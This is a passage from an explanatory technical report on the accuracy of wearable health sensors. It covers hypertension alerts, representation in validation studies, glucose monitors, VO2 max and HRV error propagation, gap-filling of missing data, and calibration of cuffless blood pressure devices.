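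Reweighting can't correct for concept shift, a change in how the signal relates to the outcome. Years of high blood pressure stiffen the arteries, and medication may lower the pressure without making them flexible again. A model trained on untreated people could then still report high blood pressure in people whose medication has brought it under control. The developer needs new cuff readings from people on medication, and perhaps a new model.

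The relationship also changes with the definition of the outcome. Apple counted an average home reading of 130/80 mmHg or higher as hypertension, following American guidelines, while European guidelines set the limit for home readings at 135/85. Based on Apple's published counts, 241 of the study's 340 alerts (71%) went to people with hypertension by the American definition, but only 151 (44%) by the European one.

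A company can't always tell from its sensor data which kind of change has happened. Suppose the share of users who receive an alert rises from 12% to 23%. With Apple's sensitivity and specificity, this would happen if the share of users with hypertension rose from 14% to 45%. But a faulty sensor could produce the same rise by increasing the false positive rate from 8% to 20%. To find out which it is, the company has to take cuff readings from some of its users.

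### Whom validation studies include

*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, 2026) reviewed 186 studies that compared optical readings from consumer wearables with a reference method. The median study had 30 participants. About 74% of the studies tested healthy people, and 44% excluded people with cardiovascular disease. Most measured pulse rate, and only seven measured blood pressure.

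Thirty-five studies, or 19%, reported participants' skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. Of these, 19 gave enough detail to estimate the share of each type, and the median share of the two darkest types was 0%. This median comes from only 876 people, and the other studies may have included more people with dark skin without recording it. The share of studies reporting skin type rose from 4% in 2019 to 38% in 2025.

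People over 65 made up 20% of all participants whose age Schipper could estimate. However, 97% of these older participants were in studies of patients, and the median study that allowed older adults to join had no participants over 65. The evidence therefore covers older people who are ill much better than those who are well, although a healthy 70-year-old is a likely buyer of a watch. These shares may also be too high, because Schipper calculated them from each study's average age and standard deviation by assuming a normal distribution.

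Whether a group is underrepresented depends on the benchmark. Schipper used equal representation, under which each of four body mass groups should make up about 25% of participants. By that standard, underweight people are badly underrepresented, at a median of 3%. But they make up only 1.6% of the general population, so a study that matched the population would need even fewer of them. Schipper recommends equal groups for comparing accuracy between groups, and groups that match the served population for measuring performance in that population.

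A company usually needs both and can get them from one study. Suppose it can test 200 people, a group of interest makes up 10% of its users, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg.

| Recruitment | Uncertainty in the smaller group's mean error | Uncertainty in the overall mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to users (180 and 20) | ±3.5 mmHg | ±1.1 mmHg |
| Equal groups (100 and 100), then reweighted to match users | ±1.6 mmHg | ±1.4 mmHg |

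Equal recruitment cuts the uncertainty for the smaller group by more than half and makes the overall figure only slightly less precise. It is the better choice for most products if the company knows its mix of users well enough to reweight the result.

### How often a hypertension alert is correct

In Apple's study, sensitivity was 41.2% (241 of 585 people with hypertension) and specificity was 92.3%. In February 2026, researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania combined these figures with a national survey to estimate what an alert means for Americans with no known hypertension. University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) gives their results by age. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 people in each age group.

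| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Correct alerts (41.2% of them) | 58 | 185 |
| False alerts (7.7% of the others) | 66 | 42 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 81% |
| Share of people without an alert who have hypertension | 9% | 34% |

(The published figure for younger people without an alert is 10%; the difference comes from rounding.) The predictive value differs only because hypertension is three times as common in the older group.

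Likelihood ratios are a shortcut to the same results for any group. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 41.2 ÷ 7.7, or 5.35, and no alert multiplies them by 58.8 ÷ 92.3, or 0.64. AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives both ratios for doctors to use. An alert raises the probability of undiagnosed hypertension from 36% to 75% for Black adults and from 24% to 63% for Hispanic adults.

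These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, but Apple's own data show that they differ by age. According to the FDA summary, after adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. Sensitivities of 37% for younger people and 53% for older people, with specificities of 94% and 86%, would fit those ratios. With these values, about 50% of alerts would be correct in people under 30 and about 76% in people over 60. The gap between the age groups would narrow from 34 percentage points to 26, so the published figures are best read as approximations.

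A predictive value from a company's study also needs to be reported with the prevalence. Google published a trial of its system in *Nature* in November 2026. According to IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026), the system had a sensitivity of 65.8%, a specificity of 90.0% and a predictive value of 80.6% in the trial. Those numbers imply that about 39% of the 196 participants had hypertension. Among people under 30, with a prevalence of 14%, only about 52% of the system's alerts would be correct. The higher sensitivity doesn't prove that Google's system is better than Apple's, because Google checked its system against a cuff worn for 24 hours, while Apple used home readings taken over a month.

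### When no alert is falsely reassuring

Apple's notification misses 59% of people with hypertension. For someone over 60, a month without an alert lowers the probability of having the condition only from 45% to 34%. Among all eligible adults, about 71% don't have hypertension before they put on the watch, by our calculation. Among those who get no alert, the figure rises only to about 79%, according to MedTech Dive.

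Researchers warn in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* that false reassurance may discourage some people from getting a proper check. Apple's setup screens state that not everyone with hypertension will receive an alert, and the FDA requires the label to say at least as much. This notice may not be enough, because a user sees it once and then gets no alert for months.

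The benefit depends on what people do next, which the analysis didn't measure. Suppose that, among 1,000 people over 60, 60% of the 450 with undiagnosed hypertension would have had a cuff check this year without the watch. Those checks would find 270 cases. If all 185 people with a correct alert get checked, the watch leads to more diagnoses overall as long as more than about 32% of the other 265 still get checked. If only 80% of those with an alert act on it, more than about 46% of the other 265 must get checked. The feature is therefore likely to help people who rarely see a doctor, but it could harm people who skip checks they would otherwise have had.

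### Glucose sensors for people without diabetes

An estimate can also fall outside its range of valid use when the same device is used for a new purpose. A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor worn on the arm that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. Engineers developed it for people with diabetes, who use it to avoid dangerously high and low glucose levels. In March 2024, the FDA cleared Dexcom's Stelo, the first such monitor that can be sold without a prescription. Its intended users include people without diabetes who want to see how food and exercise affect their glucose levels.

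HealthDay's *Continuous Glucose Monitors Overestimate Glycemic Responses* (2025) describes a University of Bath test of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 sensor in 15 healthy people. They came to the laboratory seven times and consumed either glucose or the same amount of carbohydrate from fruit, which was whole, blended or in a bought smoothie. On average, the sensor read 0.9 mmol/L higher than finger-prick blood samples, both before and after eating.

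If a sensor reads 0.9 mmol/L too high, the error would rarely change what someone with diabetes does when their glucose is 15 mmol/L. For a healthy person at 7.2, the same error gives a reading of 8.1, above the 7.8 limit that the researchers used. As a result, the sensor overstated the time participants spent above the limit about fourfold.

Subtracting 0.9 from every reading wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level, the sensor still overstated the time above the limit about twofold. It also gave the smoothie a glycaemic index of 69, compared with 53 from the finger-prick samples. This index measures the rise in glucose after a food as a percentage of the rise after pure glucose. A constant error would cancel out of the rise, so the sensor's error must have differed between foods. The main reason for a healthy person to wear a sensor is to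 compare foods, and this error would give them the wrong ranking.

The study was small, and a smoothie maker, innocent drinks, paid for it. The University of Bath states that the company had no part in the design or analysis. The result doesn't establish how accurate Stelo is, but it shows that a company has to retest a sensor when people use it for a different decision, and measure its errors in the range where healthy people's readings fall.

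Even if continuous glucose monitors are accurate, a company that uses them to advise healthy people what to eat needs evidence that following the advice helps those people. A review for *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence that the monitors improve health or prevent disease in people without diabetes, according to the University of Gothenburg's *No evidence that continuous glucose monitors improve health in people without diabetes*. The reviewers warn that people may mistake normal rises in glucose for a problem and restrict their diets unnecessarily.

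### How to set the range before release

The first requirement is to test the model on people whose data was not used to train it. If recordings from one person appear in both the training and test data, a model can learn to recognise that person and repeat their usual blood pressure. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) lists this as one reason published results can look better than they are, and notes that few commercial devices have been validated at all. Apple kept each participant in only one of its datasets.

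The next step is to test at sites that played no part in development, because clinics differ in their patients, staff and equipment. Google's trial at five US centres included about 76 people with hypertension, or roughly 15 per centre. If the system detected 10 of 15 cases at one centre, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there would run from about 42% to 85%, which is too wide to identify a centre where the system performs badly. A trial needs many more people to show that a result holds from site to site than to show that it holds on average.

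The developer then runs a stress test to find where the estimate fails. They recruit people near the expected edges of the range, such as those with very high blood pressure, obesity or cold hands, and make the test harder until the error exceeds a limit set in advance. One study of 40 people with a Pixel Watch, *Calibration-Free Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using Multimodal ECG-PPG Fusion* (2026), found larger errors in people with obesity, which suggests one edge to examine. High blood pressure is another. In *Comparison of blood pressure measurements between the Huawei Watch D smartwatch application*, researchers judged the Watch D "not highly reliable" in people with hypertension, who have the most reason to use it.

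Apple's results for skin tone show that even a large study can leave the limits of valid use untested. The company found no clinically meaningful difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of sensitivity in lighter skin to sensitivity in darker skin runs from 0.84 to 1.47. The study therefore does not rule out that the notification's sensitivity is as much as 47% higher in people with lighter skin.

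New hardware needs its own test. Mehta (2026) reports in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* that Google released its blood pressure feature in September for the Pixel Watch 3 and newer models and promised it soon for the Fitbit Air band. The trial used one consumer smartwatch, according to *智能手表能检测高血压 灵敏度与传统诊室测量相当* (孙, 2026). A band can sit differently on the wrist, so a result from a watch doesn't automatically apply to a band.

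Apple's plan for future models, which the FDA approved along with the notification, is a good way to check this. Each participant wears the old watch on one wrist and the new one on the other for 30 days, swapping them on day 15. Both watches record the same person over the same days, and the swap cancels out differences between the wrists. The new version passes if its performance is no more than a set margin below the original's.

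The range of valid use can also widen after release. In June 2026, the FDA extended Stelo's clearance, which had covered only adults, to children aged two and over, though it warns that a sensor may not last as long on a child. The agency and Dexcom relied on earlier trials in both age groups and on data from everyday use of similar sensors. Using existing data costs less than a new trial, but it is convincing only if the earlier sensors and the new one work in the same way.

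Anything the tests do not cover goes into written exclusions, which are part of a product's intended use and have legal force. Stelo, for example, is not for people on dialysis or those prone to dangerously low glucose, because it has no alarm for low levels. An exclusion in the small print protects few people when anyone can buy the product. It works much better to ask about age, pregnancy and medication during setup, and to switch the feature off when an answer falls outside the range of valid use.

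### How a system can withhold an answer

Some users are outside the range of valid use without knowing it, and others move in and out of it during the day. Software can check for this before giving an estimate. The simplest checks are fixed rules, such as Apple's requirements that the wearer sit still and that the watch collect enough data.

A more general method compares each new recording with the training data. The model turns the recording into an embedding, and the software measures how far that embedding lies from those of the study participants. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the software gives no estimate. The developer might set the cut-off so that 99% of new participants from the same population fall within it. Developers can also train several models on the same data and withhold the estimate when the models' results disagree, since results tend to diverge for kinds of recordings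 that were rare in the training data.

Both methods detect unusual signals, so they can miss a concept shift. For example, a person on blood pressure medication may have an ordinary pulse wave that means something different from the same wave in an untreated person, and only asking about medication would reveal this.

Withholding estimates can also make a product look better without improving it for anyone. Suppose a band's estimates have large errors for 10% of 800 younger users and 30% of 200 older users, or 14% overall. If the software withholds estimates from 150 of the older users and each group's error rate stays the same among those who still receive one, the overall rate falls to about 11%. A company should therefore report, for each group, both the share of people who receive an estimate and the error among those who do.

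In Apple's study, 366 of the 2,229 participants did not count towards the main result, mostly because they had too little watch or cuff data. Going by Apple's percentages, this happened to about a third of the participants with the two darkest skin types and about 14% of the others. The cause may have been missing cuff readings rather than the sensor. The gap also needs confirmation, because the table that gives these percentages contains an error that implies more women completed the study than joined it. If the gap is real, the published sensitivity is least informative about people with the darkest skin types, for whom optical sensors have particular difficulty.

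Users also need to know when the system has withheld an answer. Apple's hypertension feature only sends alerts, so a user who receives none can't tell whether the software found no signs of hypertension or lacked enough data to check for them. A message such as "not enough data this month" would be easy to add and would prevent some false reassurance.

### Whom exclusions leave out

Studies and products often exclude the people who would benefit most from a working system. Thirty-one studies in Schipper's review excluded older adults, although watches screen for conditions that are more common in old age, such as atrial fibrillation and sleep apnoea. Google's trial excluded people who had a history of cardiovascular disease or took blood pressure medication. Apple's notification excludes pregnant users, for whom high blood pressure can be an emergency.

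The argument for excluding a group is that a wrong answer can be worse than none. A pregnant user may delay calling her midwife because her watch gave no alert. But exclusion also removes the company's reason to collect the missing data, so the gap can become permanent. It saves the company money and disadvantages people who already get less from medicine.

A company can exclude a group from using an estimate and still study whether the estimate works for that group. It should say whether it excluded the group because tests showed that the estimate fails or because nobody has tested it, since only the first is a reason to stop investigating. For an untested group, volunteers can wear the device while the software records its estimates without displaying them, so that nobody acts on an unproven number. The company can then compare the estimates with cuff readings.

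Some exclusions come from the study's design and are easy to remove. Schipper suggests that many pulse studies left out older people because the studies required vigorous exercise, which could have harmed them. Researchers could have tested the same watches on older people at rest and during a gentle walk. The range of activity tested would be narrower than for younger adults, but it would cover much of what a 75-year-old does in a day.

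## How errors pass from one calculation to the next

Even within its range of valid use, an estimate has some error, and health software often uses one estimate to calculate another. For example, a watch uses heart rate to estimate fitness, and an app may then use that result to estimate how old the user's body is. Error propagation is the effect of an input's error on every quantity calculated from it. A calculation can shrink or enlarge the error. When advice depends on which category a result falls into, even a small error near a category boundary can change the advice.

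### The propagation formula

Suppose software calculates a quantity y from two inputs. If the input errors are small, the variance of the error in y is approximately:

variance of y = a² × s₁² + b² × s₂² + 2 × a × b × covariance

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (SDs) of the errors in the two inputs. The sensitivity a is the amount by which y changes when the first input rises by one unit and the second stays the same, and b is the corresponding amount for the second input. The covariance is r × s₁ × s₂, where r is the correlation between the two errors, so it is zero if they are unrelated. Each further input adds a squared term, and each further pair adds a covariance term. The standard reference is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

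The formula covers only random error. A mean error carries through to y separately. If the first input is 3 units too high on average, y shifts by about 3 × a.

VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use in hard exercise, is a good example. The unit is millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute (mL/kg/min). A watch can't measure oxygen use, and few people exercise to exhaustion, so the software has to extrapolate from easier exercise. Apple has not published its method. A simple version assumes that oxygen use rises in a straight line with heart rate:

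VO2 max = resting use + extra use × (maximum heart rate − resting heart rate) ÷ (exercise heart rate − resting heart rate)

Suppose someone uses 4 mL/kg/min of oxygen at rest and 19 more during a slow jog. Their heart rate is 60 beats per minute at rest, 125 during the jog and 190 at its maximum. The ratio of the maximum increase in heart rate to the increase during the jog is 130 ÷ 65, or 2, so their VO2 max is 4 + 2 × 19 = 42 mL/kg/min. The table shows how plausible errors in the inputs would affect that result.

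| Input | SD of its error | Sensitivity | Resulting SD in VO2 max | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra oxygen use, inferred from speed | 1 mL/kg/min | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Maximum heart rate, guessed from age | 10 beats/min | 0.29 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Exercise heart rate | 3 beats/min | −0.58 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Resting heart rate | 2 beats/min | 0.29 | 0.6 | 2% |

If the errors are independent, the SD of the result is the square root of the sum of the squared effects, about 4.0 mL/kg/min. A table like this, called an error budget, shows engineers where an improvement would help. Here, a perfect heart rate sensor would reduce the SD only from 4.0 to 3.5, because most of the error comes from guessing the maximum heart rate.

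The covariance term matters when inputs share a cause of error. The result's sensitivities to exercise and resting heart rate have opposite signs, so if the watch reads both too high, the errors partly cancel. If the sensitivities had the same sign, the errors would add.

### When the formula fails

The formula treats the calculation as a straight line near the true values, which is a poor approximation when the calculation curves strongly. Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements*, note that Apple's watch needs a heart rate only about 30% above its resting value. For the person in the example, that is a walk at 78 beats a minute, 18 above rest.

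If the watch measures walking heart rate as 6 beats per minute too low, the simple method gives a VO2 max of 61 instead of 42. If the measurement is 6 beats too high, the result is 32.5. The propagation formula predicts a change of 12.7 in either direction, but the actual changes are +19 and −9.5. The two results average almost 47, so a sensor with no mean error can still produce estimates that are too high on average. Apple's watch combines several activities, which should reduce the effect of an error in any one walk.

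The formula also fails at thresholds. A rule such as "below 38 is low fitness" has no slope to put into the formula, because the output stays the same until the input crosses 38 and then changes completely.

A Monte Carlo simulation handles both problems. The tester describes the likely errors in each input, including any correlation between them. A computer then repeatedly draws a random set of errors, adds them to the inputs, runs the product's actual calculation and records the result. From these results, the tester can calculate the mean error, the spread and the share of runs that end in the wrong category. With 100,000 runs, a share of 16% is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

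OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a supplement to the guide with the same main title, recommends Monte Carlo simulation when a straight line approximates the calculation poorly or the distribution of results is clearly skewed. More runs can't correct a wrong assumption about the inputs, so it is safer to draw the errors from a validation study than to assume they follow a normal distribution.

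### VO2 max from an Apple Watch

Two studies at University College Dublin compared Apple Watch estimates of VO2 max with a treadmill test. Participants first walked or ran outdoors with the watch until it produced an estimate. In the laboratory, they then ran at a constant speed while the slope rose every two minutes and equipment measured the oxygen they used. The first study (Lambe and colleagues) analysed 28 people wearing various models. The second, *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), analysed 35 people.

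| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Average treadmill result (mL/kg/min) | 49.35 | 51.51 |
| Mean error of the watch (mL/kg/min) | −6.07 | −6.25 |
| Mean error as a share of the average | −12.3% | −12.1% |
| SD of the errors (mL/kg/min) | 6.22 | 6.11 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 13.3% | 13.2% |

The average underestimate was about 12%. The 13% figure is the mean absolute percentage error, which ignores whether an error is positive or negative.

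Even this small difference can have a large effect when a person's true value is near a category boundary. Suppose a person's true VO2 max is 42, the next lower category covers values below 38, and the watch's random error has an SD of 4. The table shows the chance that the watch puts this person in the lower category.

| Mean error (mL/kg/min) | One reading | Average of 16 independent readings |
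|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | Less than 0.01% |
| −2.4 | 35% | 6% |
| −5.0 (12% of 42) | 60% | 85% |
| −5.5 (13% of 42) | 64% | 93% |

Averaging 16 independent readings cuts the SD from 4 to 1 but doesn't change the mean error. The person is 4 units above the boundary, so more readings make the right category more likely if the mean error is smaller than 4 units. If the mean error is larger, they make the wrong category more likely, and the user has more reason to trust the result because it is stable.

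The table includes a row for −2.4 because the underestimate may be smaller for people of ordinary fitness. In the Series 10 study, the watch underestimated VO2 max by 7.8 for the 25 of 35 participants who were in the top fitness bands for their age and sex. It read only 2.4 low for the other ten, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 low to 0.5 high. An earlier study of the Series 7, which Lambe and colleagues cite, found that the watch tended to overestimate VO2 max in people with poor fitness. The evidence therefore shows that adding 12% to every reading would be a bad correction, but not that a typical person at 42 would land in the wrong category.

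A company also can't use the SD from these studies to work out how much averaging would help. Each participant contributed one watch estimate, so the studies could not separate errors that vary between readings from those that persist in one person. Someone whose heart beats unusually fast during exercise will get a low estimate every time, so averaging 16 real readings would reduce the error by less than the table shows.

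The Series 10 watch put only five of the 35 participants in the correct fitness category. It put another 12 in a neighbouring category and was off by two or more categories for the remaining 18. Other brands may have a smaller mean error without being more reliable for an individual. A pooled analysis of 14 studies of several brands found a mean error near zero, but limits of agreement of about 10 mL/kg/min in either direction.

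These errors carry over into any later use of VO2 max, such as in Apple's Health Age or ChatGPT Health. Lambe and colleagues cite an 11% lower risk of death for each additional 3.5 mL/kg/min. If an app applied that relationship to a reading 6.25 mL/kg/min too low, it would overstate the person's risk by about 23%. Across the study's limits of agreement, its risk estimate could be from 17% too low to 84% too high.

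### Missed beats and heart rate variability

Heart rate variability (HRV) is far more sensitive to missed beats than heart rate is. Suppose a heart beats 300 times in five minutes, about once every 1,000 milliseconds, and its true HRV is 40 milliseconds. If a watch misses one beat, two intervals merge into one of about 2,000 milliseconds. The measured heart rate only falls from 60 to 59.8 beats per minute. But the HRV calculation squares the differences between neighbouring intervals, and two of those differences are now about 1,000 milliseconds, so the measured HRV rises from 40 to about 91 milliseconds.

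Many recovery and stress scores treat high HRV as a sign of rest, so a missed beat can make a tired person look well recovered. If one five-minute window in ten contains a single missed beat, the night's average HRV rises from 40 to about 45. The median of the windows would stay close to 40, so a score based on the median would be much safer.

Filters reduce this problem but introduce other errors. For two of SensorFM's HRV measures, Narayanswamy and colleagues use only the intervals between the 5th and 95th percentiles. This removes the double-length interval in the example, as long as such intervals make up less than 5% of the total, but it also removes real variation. If a healthy person's intervals follow a normal distribution, this trimming lowers their standard deviation by about 21% even when the sensor made no mistakes. That may not matter when comparing one person's nights, but it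 does when comparing the result with a medical norm.

The same software keeps a five-minute window if at least 20% of its intervals are valid, so one HRV value may be based on about 60 beats and the next on 300. The value based on 60 beats has roughly twice the random error, and those beats probably come from the moments when the wearer was stillest. A score that weights both values equally gives the less reliable one too much influence.

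### Why composite scores are hard to check

A composite score can be less reliable than it looks if the errors in its parts are correlated. Suppose a recovery score is the average of three parts, based on HRV, resting heart rate and sleep, and each part has an error SD of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the score's error has an SD of 3.5 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the SD is 5.6 points, so averaging barely reduces the error.

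High correlations between health measures are plausible because the measures often share a sensor. In *Evaluating Deep Multivariate Imputation Models on Wearable Device Data*, Goodman, Nzoyem and colleagues (2026) studied a Garmin watch worn by one person with epilepsy. Its heart rate, beat intervals, blood oxygen, breathing rate and stress score all came from the optical sensor. Garmin then used those signals to calculate sleep stages and its "Body Battery" energy score. A loose strap could affect all of these numbers at once, and a user who saw several worsen together might mistake them for independent signs of a health problem.

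An error can also enter a score twice. Fitbit estimates sleep stages partly from HRV, so if a score uses both HRV and sleep stages, an HRV error affects it directly and through the sleep stages.

Outsiders can rarely calculate the effect of an input error, because they need to know how sensitive the result is to each input, and companies usually keep their formulas secret. Even for VO2 max, which has an accepted reference method, Lambe and colleagues could not tell which inputs caused the error because Apple has not disclosed its algorithm. Readiness and recovery scores have no reference method, so when two companies' scores disagree, no laboratory measurement can show which is right.

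A tester can partly check a score by having people wear two identical watches, one on each wrist. If the differences between the two scores have an SD of 8 points, the random error of each score is about 8 ÷ √2, or 5.7 points. This check misses any error that affects both watches equally. A tester can also check whether the score predicts something measurable, such as the next day's running performance, and does so better than a simple input such as heart rate. In Goodman and colleagues' data for one user, Garmin's stress score followed heart rate so closely (a rank correlation of about 0.94) that it may have added little information.

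### Filling gaps in the record

When data are missing, software can leave the gap, which makes daily totals too low, or estimate the missing values. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM's estimates by deleting one hour from every signal in a day's record, having the model fill in the hour, and comparing the new daily totals with the originals. They report 99.7% accuracy for daily step totals.

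Most of that accuracy came from the 23 hours that were never deleted. The true average was 6,227 steps a day. With the deleted hour left blank, the average was 5,959, or 95.7% of the true figure. When the model filled the gap, the average rose to 6,208. The deleted hour contained 269 steps on average, and the model restored about 250 of them, or 93%.

That is a good result for a group average, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is for one person. If it overestimated by 200 steps for half the users and underestimated by 200 for the rest, the average would be perfect. A separate test, which compared individual values across many signals, gave much less favorable results. For one-hour gaps, SensorFM's squared error was still about half that of filling in the average. The reported 99.9% for deep sleep is harder to interpret, because the table gives people more than seven hours of deep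 sleep and 26 minutes of light sleep a night, so the labels are probably wrong.

A larger concern is that a deleted hour may not resemble a real gap. Researchers can delete only data that the watch recorded, so every test hour comes from a time when the watch was worn and working. Someone who charges a watch during the same quiet hour every evening leaves a gap that a model can fill fairly well. But if people take their watches off when they are ill, as in the earlier example of resting heart rate, the model will tend to fill the gap with values from healthy days. A watch with a loose strap often fails to detect the pulse during exercise, when heart rate is highest. If heart rate is 75 before a run and 95 after it, a straight line between them gives an average of 85, although the runner's heart rate may have been 150. A model that also uses step counts could do better, provided the accelerometer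 kept working.

Some sports, including soccer, ban wrist-worn devices during games, so a missing day in an athlete's data may be the hardest day of the week. In *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data*, Sahdra, Yacef and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of filling in missing data, using records from 231 people with 10% to 80% of the data removed. No method was best throughout. The method that estimated individual values most accurately was worse at preserving how signals change over time and relate to each other, especially when much of the data was missing. A company therefore needs to choose a method for a particular use. A method that gives good daily step totals could still distort the link between poor sleep and the next day's heart rate.

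Real gaps also tend to be longer than test gaps. In the Garmin record, about 79% of the missing heart rate minutes fell in gaps of more than an hour, and the longest gap lasted about 25 hours. Beat intervals, which would have been the most useful signal for filling these gaps, were missing whenever heart rate was. *LSM-2* (2025), which introduced the training method that SensorFM uses, found that gap length varied by sensor, with long gaps in accelerometer data and mostly shorter ones in optical data.

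Goodman and colleagues dealt with this by deleting data from complete stretches in the same pattern as real gaps, including which signals failed together. Training one model on such gaps cut its error on the longest ones by 43%. For slow-changing signals and short gaps, drawing a straight line across the gap was still the best method. *OpenMHC* (2026) uses a similar idea in a public set of tests that includes generic failures and gaps tied to particular activities and sensor limits. These tests are more realistic than deleting a random hour, but they can't recover what happened while a watch wasn't being worn.

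If the software fills a missing hour with a single best guess, every later calculation uses that guess as if it were certain. It is better to generate several plausible versions of the hour, calculate the score from each and use the spread of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. The app should also tell users how much of a total is estimated and never send an alert that depends mainly on filled data.

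### Four tests to run before release

The first test is an error budget for the whole chain, which lists how much error each stage adds to the result. A learned model has no simple formula for this, but testers can measure a stage's contribution by replacing its output with a reference measurement. For a recovery score, they could record volunteers with both a watch and an electrocardiogram and calculate the score from each set of beat intervals. The difference between the two scores is the error that the watch's optical sensor adds. They can do the same for sleep by recording volunteers overnight in a laboratory.

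Next, testers add known errors to good recordings. They might delete one beat in 300, raise heart rate by 3 beats per minute or remove the hour of a workout, then count how often the score changes category. They should also combine errors that occur together, such as those caused by a loose strap. This test is inexpensive and works even when the algorithm is secret, as long as the product accepts altered data. It measures how strongly the product reacts to an error, but not how common the error is.

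The third test compares the final output with an outcome. Even if every stage meets its own limit, the final category can still be wrong most of the time, so the company has to check the category or advice itself. The treadmill comparison did this for fitness bands. This kind of test can catch errors that nobody thought to include in the budget, but it won't show where they arose.

The product should calculate a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value for a stated share of people, such as 95%. An interval from a simulation has that coverage only if the simulation's assumptions are right, so testers need to count how often the interval contains the reference measurement in each group.

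The Series 10 results show how a range that works for participants overall can work less well for one group. If Apple added 6.25 to every reading and gave a range of 12 on either side, based on the overall SD, the range would contain about 95% of all participants' true values, assuming normally distributed errors. But the watch read 8.6 low on average for women and 3.8 low for men, and the women's errors varied more. The range would therefore contain the true value for about 98% of men and 92% of women, and most of the women outside it would be fitter than its upper limit indicated. The cause of this difference is uncertain because there were only 17 men and 18 women, and more of the women were very fit. Even with 100 people in a group, a measured coverage of 95% has a confidence interval from about 89% to 98%, which narrows to about 92% to 97% with 400 people.

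A company can always get good coverage by making the range very wide, so it should also report the width. Someone with a corrected estimate of 42 would have a range of 30 to 54, which spans several fitness bands. The app should show that range instead of naming one band.

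## Errors that persist or build up during continuous monitoring

A band worn all day can repeat the same estimate thousands of times. Averaging removes errors that vary at random from one reading to the next, but many errors last minutes, weeks or as long as the person wears the device. The problem is clearest in cuffless blood pressure monitors, because many of them rely on a single cuff measurement for weeks.

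### How many independent readings a day contains

One person's readings tend to share errors, so they are worth fewer independent checks than their number suggests. For n readings whose errors have a standard deviation (SD) of s, the variance of their average is:

variance of average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k ÷ n) × rₖ)

Here rₖ is the correlation between errors k readings apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the errors are independent, every rₖ is zero and the variance is s² ÷ n. Often the correlation shrinks by about the same factor at each step, so rₖ = rᵏ, where r is the correlation between one error and the next (the lag-one correlation). In that case, when n is large, the mean of n readings is about as precise as the mean of n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) independent ones.

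A band that takes a reading every minute produces 1,440 a day. If the errors have a lag-one correlation of 0.95, the day's readings are equivalent to 1,440 × 0.05 ÷ 1.95, or about 37, independent readings. If the standard deviation of the errors (s) is 8 mmHg, the 95% range for the error in the daily average is about ±2.6 mmHg, compared with ±0.4 mmHg for 1,440 independent readings.

Measuring more often hardly helps. A reading every ten minutes (144 a day) would be worth about 36 independent readings, and a reading every second (86,400 a day) would be worth only 37. To estimate r, a tester needs a reference device on the same person throughout the day, because the person's true blood pressure also changes gradually and the band's readings alone can't separate those changes from error.

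Some errors last for a whole session, although the simplified formula assumes that they fade. *Reliability and Safety of Smartwatch Blood Pressure and Oxygen Saturation Measurements* compared a Samsung Galaxy Watch 6 with a reference device in older adults. Diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers) differed significantly between the devices in all three sessions. But the difference in the first session was in the opposite direction to the other two, so the overall average showed no significant difference. Averaging more readings from the band does not reduce an error that never fades, such as one from a bad calibration.

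### What calibration to a user can hide

Once a user has entered a cuff reading to calibrate a band, the band calculates:

estimate = cuff reading at calibration + estimated change since then

Any error in that cuff reading carries over into every estimate until the next calibration. Calibrating a watch on one wrist with a cuff on the other arm also builds any difference in pressure between the arms into the readings. A position paper from the Korean Society of Hypertension, *Smartphone / smartwatch-based cuffless blood pressure measurement*, reports that systolic pressure differs between a person's two arms by 3.3 mmHg on average, and by 10 mmHg or more in 5–10% of people. It recommends three cuff measurements at least two minutes apart, and a new calibration whenever the user moves the watch to the other wrist.

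Calibration can also make a useless device look accurate. Suppose a blood pressure band has no working sensor and repeats the calibration value. A company calibrates it on 85 people and tests it half an hour later, while they are still sitting quietly. If their blood pressures have changed at random with an SD of 5 mmHg, the band's errors have a mean of about 0 and an SD of 5 mmHg, within the common limits of 5 mmHg for the mean and 8 mmHg for the SD.

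The American Heart Association's *Cuffless Devices for the Measurement of Blood Pressure* (2025) warns that most validation still takes place in static settings immediately after calibration. *Improved agreement and diagnostic accuracy* describes an older European protocol that takes about 25 minutes, in calm surroundings, after the initial calibration. A calibrated device therefore needs to be more accurate than a simple guess that repeats the calibration value.

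### How a calibration goes out of date

Calibration drift is a gradual change in the relationship between the sensor's signal and the user's blood pressure, which happens as arteries stiffen, weight changes and straps stretch. Samsung asks users to recalibrate every 28 days for this reason, according to *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring*.

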